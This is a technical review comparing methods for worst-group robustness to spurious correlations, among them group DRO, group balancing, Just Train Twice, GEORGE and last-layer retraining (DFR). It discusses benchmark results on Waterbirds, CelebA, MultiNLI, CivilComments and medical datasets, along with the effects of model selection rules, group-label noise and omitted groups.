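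An example with a single measurement illustrates their argument. Suppose two classes are normally distributed around −3 and +3, with a standard deviation of 1, and the training data hold 1,000 examples of the first class and 10 of the second. On average, the highest of 1,000 normal draws is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest of 10 is 1.5 below it. The large class therefore extends to about 0.2 and the small class begins at about 1.5, which puts the maximum-margin boundary halfway between, at about 0.85. The ideal boundary for the worse-off class is 0. The classifier gets 1.6% of the small class wrong with the boundary at 0.85, compared with 0.13% at 0.

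Discarding 990 examples of the large class moves the boundary back toward 0, because the two classes then extend equally far toward each other on average. Chance still shifts the boundary by about 0.3 in a typical sample, which raises the error of the worse-off class to about 0.4%. That is still only a quarter of its error with the full data, but the large class is misclassified more often than before.

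The benefit of subsampling depends on the tails of the distribution. If the measurements are uniformly distributed up to a fixed limit, the most extreme of 10 examples is already fairly close to that limit, and the most extreme of 1,000 is only slightly closer. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that subsampling makes no difference in this case. They obtained similar results for equal-sized classes that each contain a large and a small group, where the imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it, and extended the results to data with many noisy dimensions.

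The theory assumes a linear classifier that fits its training data perfectly. It explains why subsampling can beat ERM, or any fixed positive weighting, after long training. It doesn't establish whether subsampling will beat group DRO with early stopping, the comparison that matters in practice.

### The exception: MultiNLI

Group DRO beat the next-best method on MultiNLI by 8.4 points, far more than the search could plausibly produce by chance. Its score was also similar in the two studies, at 77.7% in 2019 and 78.0% in 2021. These results are the best evidence that the worst-case objective can improve performance beyond what the group labels alone provide.

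Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the reason is a weak spurious correlation. Only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so relying on negation helps a network little, and it must learn other features anyway. Full balancing is then excessive. It removes the correlation, but subsampling discards 96% of the data, and they argue that early-stopped reweighting has a similar effect. Group DRO, by contrast, can raise a rare group's weight by only as much as that group's loss requires. Sagawa and colleagues explain the failure of upweighting in a similar way, saying that it seemed to improve the fit to the rare group but worsen the fit to the others.

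One comparison casts doubt on the conjecture. The best reweighted model stopped after two epochs, when it had seen about 64% of the largest group by the paper's formula. Subsampling keeps about 2% of that group. If lost data were the main drawback of balancing, reweighting should have done much better than subsampling, but reweighting scored 69.6% and subsampling 68.9%.

CivilComments doesn't fit well either. Mentioning an identity raises the share of toxic comments from 8% to 16%, so "non-toxic" is by far the better guess either way. A network can gain little from that correlation, yet group DRO scored slightly below both forms of group balancing. The paper's only direct illustration is one sentence pair that group DRO classified correctly and the balancing methods did not, and the authors call it cherry-picked.

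Full balancing gives pairs that combine entailment with a negation word about 23 times their natural share. If group DRO wins because it is gentler, fixed weights that give those pairs perhaps five or ten times their natural share should close much of the gap. That would be a better test, but neither study tried such intermediate weights.

### Can fixed weights reproduce group DRO?

Some fixed weighting of the groups can reproduce the group DRO model when the loss is convex, but Sagawa and colleagues showed that this can fail for non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks. A simplified version of their counterexample has two groups and three possible models:

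| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO chooses C. If group 1 has a fixed weight w and group 2 has a weight of 1 − w, the weighted loss is 1 − w for A, w for B and 0.6 for C. Either w or 1 − w is always 0.5 or less, so A or B always has a lower weighted loss than C, and no fixed weights can lead to the model that group DRO chooses.

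This could not happen with a convex loss, because the model halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each group and would be better than C.

The counterexample shows that fixed weights may be insufficient, but not that they usually are. It also concerns the lowest point of the weighted loss, while neural network training may settle at any point where the gradient is close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues note that, under regularity conditions, the group DRO solution is such a point for some fixed weighting, so training with those weights could reach it, depending on where training starts. But the right weights depend on the group DRO solution, so finding them is no easier than running group DRO. Weights based on group size are only a guess, which seems to work on three of the four datasets and to fail on MultiNLI. Retraining BERT with weights fixed at their averages from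 a group DRO run would show whether the weights have to change during training.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Shen and Zhao (2025), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, retrained group DRO and both kinds of group balancing. They used default learning rates and chose models by average validation accuracy, which suits the aim of their own method but not group DRO's. They used two of the standard datasets and ColorMNIST, in which each handwritten digit has its own color except in either 2% or 0.5% of the training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent over three runs.

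| Method | Waterbirds | CivilComments | ColorMNIST, 2% | ColorMNIST, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.8 ± 0.3 | 48.2 ± 2.6 | 56.8 ± 0.2 | 1.1 ± 0.4 |
| Group resampling | 80.7 ± 1.9 | 62.2 ± 1.7 | 92.0 ± 1.7 | 66.4 ± 2.3 |
| Group reweighting | 81.2 ± 2.2 | 58.3 ± 2.1 | 91.5 ± 1.8 | 57.8 ± 1.8 |
| Group DRO | 83.6 ± 1.9 | 56.5 ± 1.9 | 40.9 ± 1.2 | 9.0 ± 0.1 |

With this lighter tuning, group DRO beat ERM by 16 points on Waterbirds but beat balancing by only 2 to 3. It did worse than balancing on CivilComments and far worse on ColorMNIST, where it also did worse than ERM with 2% exceptions. ColorMNIST's ten digits and ten colors make up to 100 groups, most of them tiny, which may be too many for group DRO's weights to adapt to without further tuning. These results don't contradict those of 2021, but they don't include MultiNLI, where group DRO was strongest.

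Results also depend on how the groups are defined. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tried group DRO and resampling with different divisions of the same data. Some divisions improved on the baseline, but others lowered worst-group accuracy. Group DRO's success with 64 rough groups on CelebA in 2019 may therefore not carry over to other data.

Delzer and Bender also ran group DRO on training sets of about 800 images. It usually corrected models more than retraining only the last layer did. In one version of a synthetic dataset called Squares, the original model misclassified nearly all the minority examples. With group DRO, the model classified about half of them correctly, but its accuracy on the majority groups fell somewhat.

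Some recent papers list scores for group DRO but provide no new evidence on it. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, state that they did not retrain group DRO on any dataset. They credit Sagawa and colleagues with its scores of 90.7% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, but the 2019 comparison has 91.4% and 88.9%. Their ERM scores, 63.3% and 40.3%, are also copied. Their table therefore repeats a 27-point gap on Waterbirds that better tuning had reduced to less than two points five years earlier.

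The copied baseline also makes new methods look better than they should. Garg and colleagues' method scored 88.0% on Waterbirds after a search of at least 50 trials. That is 25 points above the ERM score in their table, but only 2.5 above the well-tuned ERM score from 2021. Other papers rerun group DRO. *AIA$^{2}$* (2026), for example, trains it on the same network as its ERM baseline, which at least rules out differences in architecture.

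## How much do the reported gains depend on group labels in the validation data?

Group labels can affect a result even if the training algorithm never uses them, because researchers often choose hyperparameters and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on group-labeled validation data. In published comparisons, they have usually tuned even methods that train without group labels, including ERM and CVaR, this way.

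The selection rule matters because worst-group accuracy can fall sharply while average accuracy hardly changes. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training data. If accuracy on them falls by 40 points and nothing else changes, average accuracy falls by only 0.34 points, which a small improvement in the other groups would hide. Idrissi and colleagues found that with group DRO and both kinds of reweighting, worst-group accuracy peaked early and then declined, which average accuracy barely reflects. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) report that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker L2 penalties and longer training, the conditions under which reweighting and group DRO lose their effect.

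### The cost of selecting by average accuracy

Idrissi and colleagues measured worst-group test accuracy when researchers select every method by average validation accuracy instead. The table gives the results in percent, averaged over the four standard datasets.

| Method | Group labels in training | Selected by worst group | Selected by average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
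| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

Group DRO's average advantage over ERM is 7.0 points when both are selected by worst-group accuracy. Each method loses more than twice that much when the selection rule changes. ERM with group labels only in the validation data beats group DRO with group labels only in the training data by about 8 points. Labeling the validation data also requires fewer group labels, since the standard validation sets are 2 to 10 times smaller than the training sets.

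Group DRO still leads ERM by 7.7 points when models are selected by average accuracy, so its advantage is not an artifact of selection. The problem arises when a comparison mixes the two selection rules, or when a paper presents a method as needing no group labels but uses them to select the model. A team that has group labels for training can set some aside for validation, but a team with none can use only the first four methods. Its best score is then 63.1%, with class reweighting, which is 17 points below fully labeled group DRO.

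### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses the mistakes of one model to guess which examples belong to rare groups:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of epochs, T.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model on all the data, repeating each of those examples λ times per epoch.

If the first model trains for too long, it fits all the training data and makes no mistakes for JTT to collect. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. The first model misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, which made up 19% of its mistakes but only 1.2% of the training data. On MultiNLI, the worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the mistakes, and JTT helped less there.

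When models were selected by worst-group validation accuracy, JTT beat ERM on all four datasets and closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. On two of the datasets, Liu and colleagues also selected the group-free methods by average accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent. One of the methods in it, Learning from Failure, trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the examples that are hard for that network.

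| Method | Waterbirds, by average | Waterbirds, by worst group | CelebA, by average | CelebA, by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

JTT tuned without group labels did worse than ERM tuned with them. The ERM models scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. JTT with λ = 1 is the same as ERM, so tuning for average accuracy can remove JTT's benefit by favoring settings that make it resemble ERM.

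More tuning also reduced JTT's lead when group labels were available. In the wider search by Idrissi and colleagues, JTT beat ERM by only 0.6 points on average. It gained 6.5 points on CivilComments, where class reweighting gained almost as much, and lost 4.1 on CelebA.

JTT resembles CVaR in giving more weight to examples with high losses, but it chooses them once, while CVaR chooses again at every step. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the examples CVaR selected varied between 1% and 10%. When Liu and colleagues updated JTT's list of misclassified examples every 10 or 20 epochs, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1% and 72.1%, respectively. Updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%, slightly better than never updating it. They conclude that keeping the list fixed appears critical, but the 50-epoch result suggests it may only need to stay fixed for long enough.

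### GEORGE

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) presents GEORGE, a method that uses no group labels, even for choosing a checkpoint. GEORGE trains an ERM model and clusters each class's examples by their features in the network's second-to-last layer. It then runs group DRO with the clusters as groups and keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

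On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 63.3% to 76.2% without using group labels in the validation data. When Sohoni and colleagues chose checkpoints by true worst-group accuracy, ERM reached 68.8% and GEORGE 83.8%. Clustering therefore improved training under either rule, but GEORGE scored 7.6 points lower without the validation labels. That gap almost disappeared when the researchers stopped weighting the validation data to match the skewed training set, which raised GEORGE's score without labels to 83.3%. This result depends on the balanced Waterbirds validation set, which a team without group labels could not create.

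GEORGE did much worse on CelebA, where it reached 53.7%, compared with 40.3% for ERM and 89.3% for group DRO with the true groups. The cluster that best matched blond men included most of them, but they could make up as little as 14% of it. Clustering with features from a separate pretrained network made the groups much purer and raised the score to 87.3%. However, those features did worse than the original ones on the other datasets, and Sohoni and colleagues had no automatic rule for choosing between them, so a user without group labels would not know which to use.

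Garg and colleagues copied scores from earlier papers that used different rules for selecting models. Their ERM scores match those of Sohoni and colleagues, who selected by average accuracy, while their JTT scores came from selection by worst-group accuracy. Part of the apparent gap between the two methods therefore comes from the difference in selection rules.

### What can replace group labels?

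The simplest substitute for worst-group accuracy is worst-class accuracy, which needs only the ordinary labels. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses it when the attributes that divide classes into groups are unknown. Worst-class accuracy is more sensitive than average accuracy to a drop in one group. On CelebA, a 40-point fall in accuracy among blond men lowers accuracy on the blond class by 2.3 points, about seven times its effect on average accuracy. The advantage is smaller on MultiNLI, whose three classes are about equally large.

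Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran several methods under both rules in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. Their method, MARLA, leaves the ERM network unchanged and adds a small correction to its outputs. The table compares the worst-group test accuracy of MARLA and CVaR, in percent. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, GRACE contains records of patients with acute heart disease, and MIMIC-IV contains hospital records.

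| Dataset | CVaR, by worst class | CVaR, by worst group | MARLA, by worst class | MARLA, by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.5 | 75.5 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| CelebA | 60.2 | 62.2 | 82.8 | 85.0 |
| CivilComments | 62.9 | 68.7 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| MultiNLI | 48.2 | 63.0 | 69.7 | 69.6 |
| CheXpert | 50.2 | 50.2 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| GRACE | 88.7 | 88.9 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| MIMIC-IV | 38.3 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 79.0 |

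How well worst-class selection substitutes for group labels depends on the method. It lowered MARLA's score by less than 1 point on average and CVaR's by almost 9, mostly because of MIMIC-IV and MultiNLI. JTT dropped from 90.2% to 67.2% on GRACE, where ERM scored 93.3%. MARLA may have lost less because it changes few parameters and so has fewer bad settings to choose from.

A second substitute is to infer groups in the validation data. On CelebA, GEORGE's clusters overestimated worst-group accuracy. Accuracy in the worst cluster was 56.7% for ERM and 70.8% for GEORGE, while true worst-group accuracy was 40.3% and 53.7%. But the clusters ranked the two models correctly, and model selection requires only a correct ranking.

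Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, split the validation data into two parts in which the spurious correlation appeared to differ, and divided each part by class. They chose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst subset. Within a class, the minority group's share differed between the two parts by 28.7 percentage points on average. They reported near-optimal results on datasets with spurious correlations, but the version they promote for MultiNLI and CivilComments used true group labels for selection.

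### How noisy is selection by the worst group?

True group labels don't make selection precise if the smallest validation group is small. With n examples and a true accuracy of p, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a group with 100 validation examples and a model that is 85% accurate on it, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 3.6 points. If a researcher tries 50 such models and their measurement errors are independent, the best one will score about 93% by luck. In practice the errors are correlated because every model is scored on the same examples, so the best score overstates accuracy by less. If two equally accurate models differ in correctness on 10 of the 100 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points.

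Small validation sets can still be useful, because bad settings are often much worse than good ones. Liu and colleagues cut the CelebA validation set to 993 images, which would include only about eight blond men, and JTT still reached 82.2% accuracy in the worst group. On Waterbirds, it reached 86.9% with 119 validation images but 76.0% with half as many. With samples this small, researchers can rule out a setting that gets most of a group wrong, but they cannot tell whether 87% is better than 85%.

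Garg and colleagues allow for this noise when they decide how many branches to give a tree-shaped classifier. They infer groups from its predictions and reject a deeper tree only if accuracy in the worst inferred group falls more than 1.96 standard errors below the best so far.

### Wrong group labels

A low error rate in the group labels can badly distort group balancing when one group is rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples belong to minority groups, about the same share as in Waterbirds, and annotators record the wrong attribute for 5% of examples at random. They label 475 minority examples correctly but also label 475 of the 9,500 majority examples as minority, so half of the examples labeled minority are actually majority examples. Balancing the labeled groups then gives the true minority about 25% of the weight instead of the intended 50%.

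In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) proved that subsampling and reweighting have the same worst-group accuracy for a linear classifier with squared loss and unlimited data, and that this accuracy declines to that of ERM as the error rate in the domain labels approaches 50%. The proof assumes two equally common classes, two attribute values, and groups with symmetric distributions of the same shape. It also assumes that the class and the attribute shift the features in directions that do not interfere with each other.

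The theorem does not cover group DRO, which could partly compensate by giving the apparent minority more than half the weight. Stromberg and colleagues report that a method that infers the minority from a model's mistakes beat methods that rely on group labels, even when only 5% of those labels were wrong. Their experiments retrained only the last layer and used a validation set with correct group labels to choose settings.

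Errors in the group labels in the validation data would cause a different problem, because they can make a model's accuracy on the minority look higher than it is. If a model is right on 60% of the minority and 98% of the majority, but half the examples labeled as minority actually belong to the majority, its measured minority accuracy will be 79%.

Groups based on the wrong attribute can still help if that attribute is closely related to the right one. When Sagawa and colleagues used lipstick in place of gender to define groups in CelebA, group DRO kept most of its advantage over ERM. This is a favorable case because few men wear lipstick.

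### Groups missing from the list

Group DRO can also harm a group that nobody listed. Take two models and three groups, with these error rates:

| Model | Group A (80% of data) | Group B (10%) | Group C (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 45% | 14% |

ERM chooses model 1. If the list contains only groups A and B, group DRO chooses model 2, and the error on group C rises from 20% to 45%. If the list included all three, group DRO would also choose model 1.

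Gourabathina and colleagues proved a general version. They assume at least two non-overlapping groups, each with a positive share of the population, and compare exact solutions of the two objectives on the whole population. They show that there is always at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either the ERM model is also optimal for group DRO on the remaining groups, or some group DRO solution has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group. The main step in the proof is that ERM minimizes a weighted average of the group losses, so any model whose group losses differ from ERM's must be worse than ERM on at least one group. The result doesn't show which group this is or how large the harm is. If several group DRO solutions tie, only one of them has to be worse.

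They also simulated an unlisted group whose spurious correlations were the reverse of those in the listed groups. Group DRO was 6 to 40 points less accurate than ERM on the unlisted group in all 12 settings they tabulated. But their version of group DRO gave that group's examples zero weight, while ERM trained on them. In real data, people from an unlisted group usually fall into one of the listed groups and still influence training, so the simulation probably exaggerates the harm.

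Their tests on real data are more favorable to group DRO. With groups based only on race or only on gender, it scored about 70% on CheXpert in the worst combination of race and gender, compared with 41.7% for ERM. Most of that gain may come from balancing the classes, because retraining the classifier on balanced classes scored about 71%. On CivilComments, with groups based on one identity at a time, group DRO scored 63% to 67% in the worst group across all identities. ERM scored 48.0% in this comparison but 63.2% elsewhere in the same paper, so group DRO's gain could be between zero and 19 points.

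## Can retraining only the last layer do as well as group DRO?

Researchers can use group-labeled validation data to train part of a model as well as to select one. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which takes a network trained with ERM and trains a new final layer on this data, leaving the other layers unchanged. DFR needs no group labels for the training data, yet its worst-group accuracy came within about a percentage point of group DRO's, or exceeded it, on every standard dataset except MultiNLI.

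### How deep feature reweighting works

The layers before the last one turn each input into a list of numbers, its features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. DFR changes only these weights:

1. Train a network with ERM on the whole training set.
2. Discard the final layer, run held-out examples through the remaining layers, and record their features.
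3. Take every held-out example from the smallest group and draw an equal number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from the features of this balanced subset.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the weights.

Write z_i for the features of example i and y_i for its label. With two classes, step 4 solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w\cdot z_i + b,\; y_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

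The last term is an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. On Waterbirds the balanced subset has only about 500 images for 2,048 weights, and worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% without the penalty. The penalty's strength, λ, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the regression on half of the validation data, chose λ by worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refitted on both halves.

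Discarding examples in step 3 seems to matter too. Keeping all the CelebA validation data and drawing from each group equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 67.7% instead of 88.3%. That version also lacked the L1 penalty and the averaging, but in separate tests each of those added only 2 or 3 points on CelebA.

### Results beside group DRO

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. Group DRO used group labels for the training and validation examples, while DFR used them only for the validation examples.

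| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR | Training examples | Validation examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 4,795 | 1,199 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 162,770 | about 20,000 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 | 206,175 | 82,462 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 269,038 | 45,180 |

DFR was 1.5 points ahead of group DRO on Waterbirds, 3 points behind on MultiNLI, and about equal on the other two datasets. Its average accuracy was within 2 points of group DRO's on all four. The group DRO scores on the first three datasets are identical to those from 2019, so Kirichenko and colleagues probably copied them. They trained their ERM networks without early stopping or any selection by group, which makes DFR's gain over ERM look larger than it is. That gain is 41 points on CelebA, but over the well-tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues, DFR gains 7 to 9 points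 on each dataset.

DFR is also less sensitive to how the first network was trained. Across eight settings on Waterbirds, the ERM networks scored between 24.1% and 76.5% in the worst group before DFR and between 88.0% and 93.1% after it. A team can therefore train one network and correct it in minutes, while tuning group DRO requires training the whole network many times.

### Had the network already learned the relevant feature?

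DFR keeps the features, so its success implies that they already contained the information needed to classify the rare groups. The original final layer gave that information too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found that on Waterbirds, a network's output for an image is roughly the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a positive output means "waterbird", and in an image of a waterbird on land, the bird contributes +2 and the background −3. The total is −1, so the network misclassifies the image. If a new final layer cuts the background's contribution to −0.5 and leaves the bird's at +2, the total becomes +1.5 and the classification is correct.

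If this account is right, ERM networks should do well when the background is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then tested them on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain gray background. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training images with the usual background | Ordinary test images | Gray background |
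|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The correlation hardly affected how well the networks could classify birds on a gray background, even when the training data contained no birds on their less common background. The results were similar when the task was to recognize the background and the bird was the spurious attribute.

But these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and may have learned to recognize birds there. An ImageNet network scored 88.7% after refitting only its last layer, with no fine-tuning on Waterbirds. Without pretraining, DFR reached only 53.9%. So Waterbirds is poor evidence that ERM learns the relevant feature from skewed data. CelebA is better evidence, because DFR scored 85.0% there without pretraining, compared with 39.8% for the ERM network it started from.

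Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder-to-recognize digit, piece of clothing or vehicle in the bottom half. The bottom half determined the label, and the top half matched it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 95% and 99%, refitting the last layer brought worst-group accuracy close to that of a network trained on images without the top digits.

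When the correlation was 100%, the original networks ignored the bottom half and got every image in the worst group wrong. Refitting recovered high accuracy for digits and clothing but not for vehicles. A control network, trained on the top digits alone and then refitted to classify the bottom halves, reached 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. The network trained on whole images beat this control only on digits, with 99%, so its success with clothing is not clear evidence that it had learned features of clothing from those images. ERM thus seems to learn the harder feature when the correlation has a few exceptions, but it may not when there are none.

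*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) applied the same test to networks trained for group robustness. The researchers refitted the last layer of each network on held-out data without the spurious correlation, so that differences in accuracy reflected the quality of the features. On several image and text problems, features from ERM were highly competitive with those from specialized methods, including group DRO. Architecture and pretraining had a large effect on feature quality, but strong regularization was not necessary for good features. Since group DRO needs strong regularization or early stopping to beat ERM, this suggests that regularization mainly helps it find a better final layer rather than better features.

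Retraining the last layer can correct only so much. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture instead of shape. On test images where the two conflicted, a ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

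### Is the comparison with group DRO fair?

DFR needs fewer group labels than group DRO but fits its last layer to validation data, which group DRO uses only to choose settings. On Waterbirds, this gives DFR about 125 additional images of waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set. The comparison therefore does not train the two methods on equal data, although Kirichenko and colleagues sensibly argue that anyone with group-labeled data should use it to improve the model and not only for tuning.

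Fine-tuning a whole ImageNet-pretrained network for ten epochs on the balanced validation images, without the training set, achieved most of DFR's gain over ERM. Worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

They also tested two versions of DFR that use validation data only for tuning, as group DRO does. One refits the last layer on a balanced subset of the training data. The other does the same, but its network first learns its features without examples from the rare groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

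| Dataset | Group DRO | DFR on training data | DFR on training data, rare groups withheld at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.4 | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 88.9 | 80.7 | 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 77.7 | 71.5 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 69.9 | 58.0 | 66.5 |

The simpler version was 7 points worse than group DRO on average. A network that has already fitted the rare training examples, partly by memorizing them, produces different features for them than for new examples from the same groups, so a last layer fitted to the training examples' features works less well on new examples. Withholding the rare groups avoids this problem and reduces the average gap to 2.4 points, but it requires group labels for the whole training set, so DFR loses its main practical advantage.

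With equal data, group DRO keeps a small lead, mostly on the two text datasets. But even on MultiNLI, the worst-case objective looks less important than it did in the comparison with simple balancing. DFR with withheld groups scored 73.0% there, compared with 69.6% for the better of the two ways of balancing the whole training set. Learning features from nearly all the data and balancing only the last layer may therefore account for part of group DRO's gain over balancing.

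Spread Spurious Attribute uses the same group-labeled validation data as DFR, but uses it to infer the groups of the training examples. It averaged 81.3% across the four datasets and DFR averaged 81.5%, with each ahead on two. Kirichenko and colleagues did not try adding the validation data to group DRO's training set, which would be the most direct test.

### Using fewer group labels

Some later work reduces the need for a balanced set. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Qiu and colleagues that holds out a random subset of the training examples, then refits the last layer on them, giving more weight to those with high losses. As in Just Train Twice, a high loss is treated as a sign that an example may belong to a rare group. Because the network was not trained on the held-out examples, long training cannot drive their losses to zero. But mislabeled examples will also have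 high losses, so the method could share CVaR's sensitivity to label errors.

### Medical images

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Colored patches stuck to the skin appear in 46% of the 14,445 benign training images and in none of the 1,914 malignant ones. They created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images, 60 for validation and 479 for testing. The balanced validation set had 240 images. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

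| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Average | 90.1 | 87.4 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one that had the lowest accuracy under ERM. By the usual definition, it rose only to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the new worst group.

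These figures are weak evidence about the spurious correlation itself. Adding a patch did not make the ERM network worse at recognizing malignant lesions, so its low accuracy on them probably came mostly from the shortage of malignant training images, which DFR's balanced subset corrects. The 98.6% after DFR may be too high, because every malignant image with a patch had been edited, and the new last layer could have learned to recognize the editing.

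Le and colleagues mainly object to how the corrected network reaches its answers. They mapped which parts of an image activated individual features. DFR gave zero weight to features that responded only to patches and kept some that responded only to lesions. But it also kept features that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. If a feature added the two signals, the final layer could use another feature to subtract the patch signal. But these features lose the lesion signal when a patch is present, and subtraction cannot recover it. The evidence is a set of selected examples, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate. They did not test group DRO, which could have the same problem.

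### Small datasets

In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared DFR and group DRO on five image datasets:

- Squares asks whether a small square is bright or dark, and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling has a watermark whose opacity is correlated with smiling.
- CelebA Blond uses gender as the spurious attribute, as in the standard version.
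- Camelyon17 has tissue images from two hospitals with different color casts, and the task is to detect cancer.
- Follicles asks for the stage of development of ovarian follicles, which is correlated with their size.

For the first four, Delzer and Bender used 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the attribute matched the class in 98% of images, leaving two rare groups with eight training images each. The asymmetric versions had one rare group, also with eight. Follicles had 1,205 training images, with at least 93 in every group. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with ERM and then applied each method to the trained network. The table gives the average of the four group accuracies, followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent.

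| Dataset | Average: ERM | DFR | Group DRO | Worst group: ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
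| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than DFR in seven of the nine comparisons, averaging 48% compared with 36%. Group DRO led in only five of the nine by average group accuracy, which Delzer and Bender used to select models. Their text lists three cases where DFR was ahead, but their table shows four. Individual results are unreliable because each rare group had only two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

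The study also put DFR at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen, using only 32 for each dataset except Follicles. They also adjusted the existing last layer without regularization, whereas the original method fits a new one with an L1 penalty. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the layer barely changed. On Follicles, where the network had classified only 81.6% of the retraining images correctly, DFR did better than group DRO. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that held-out data would probably have improved DFR's results.

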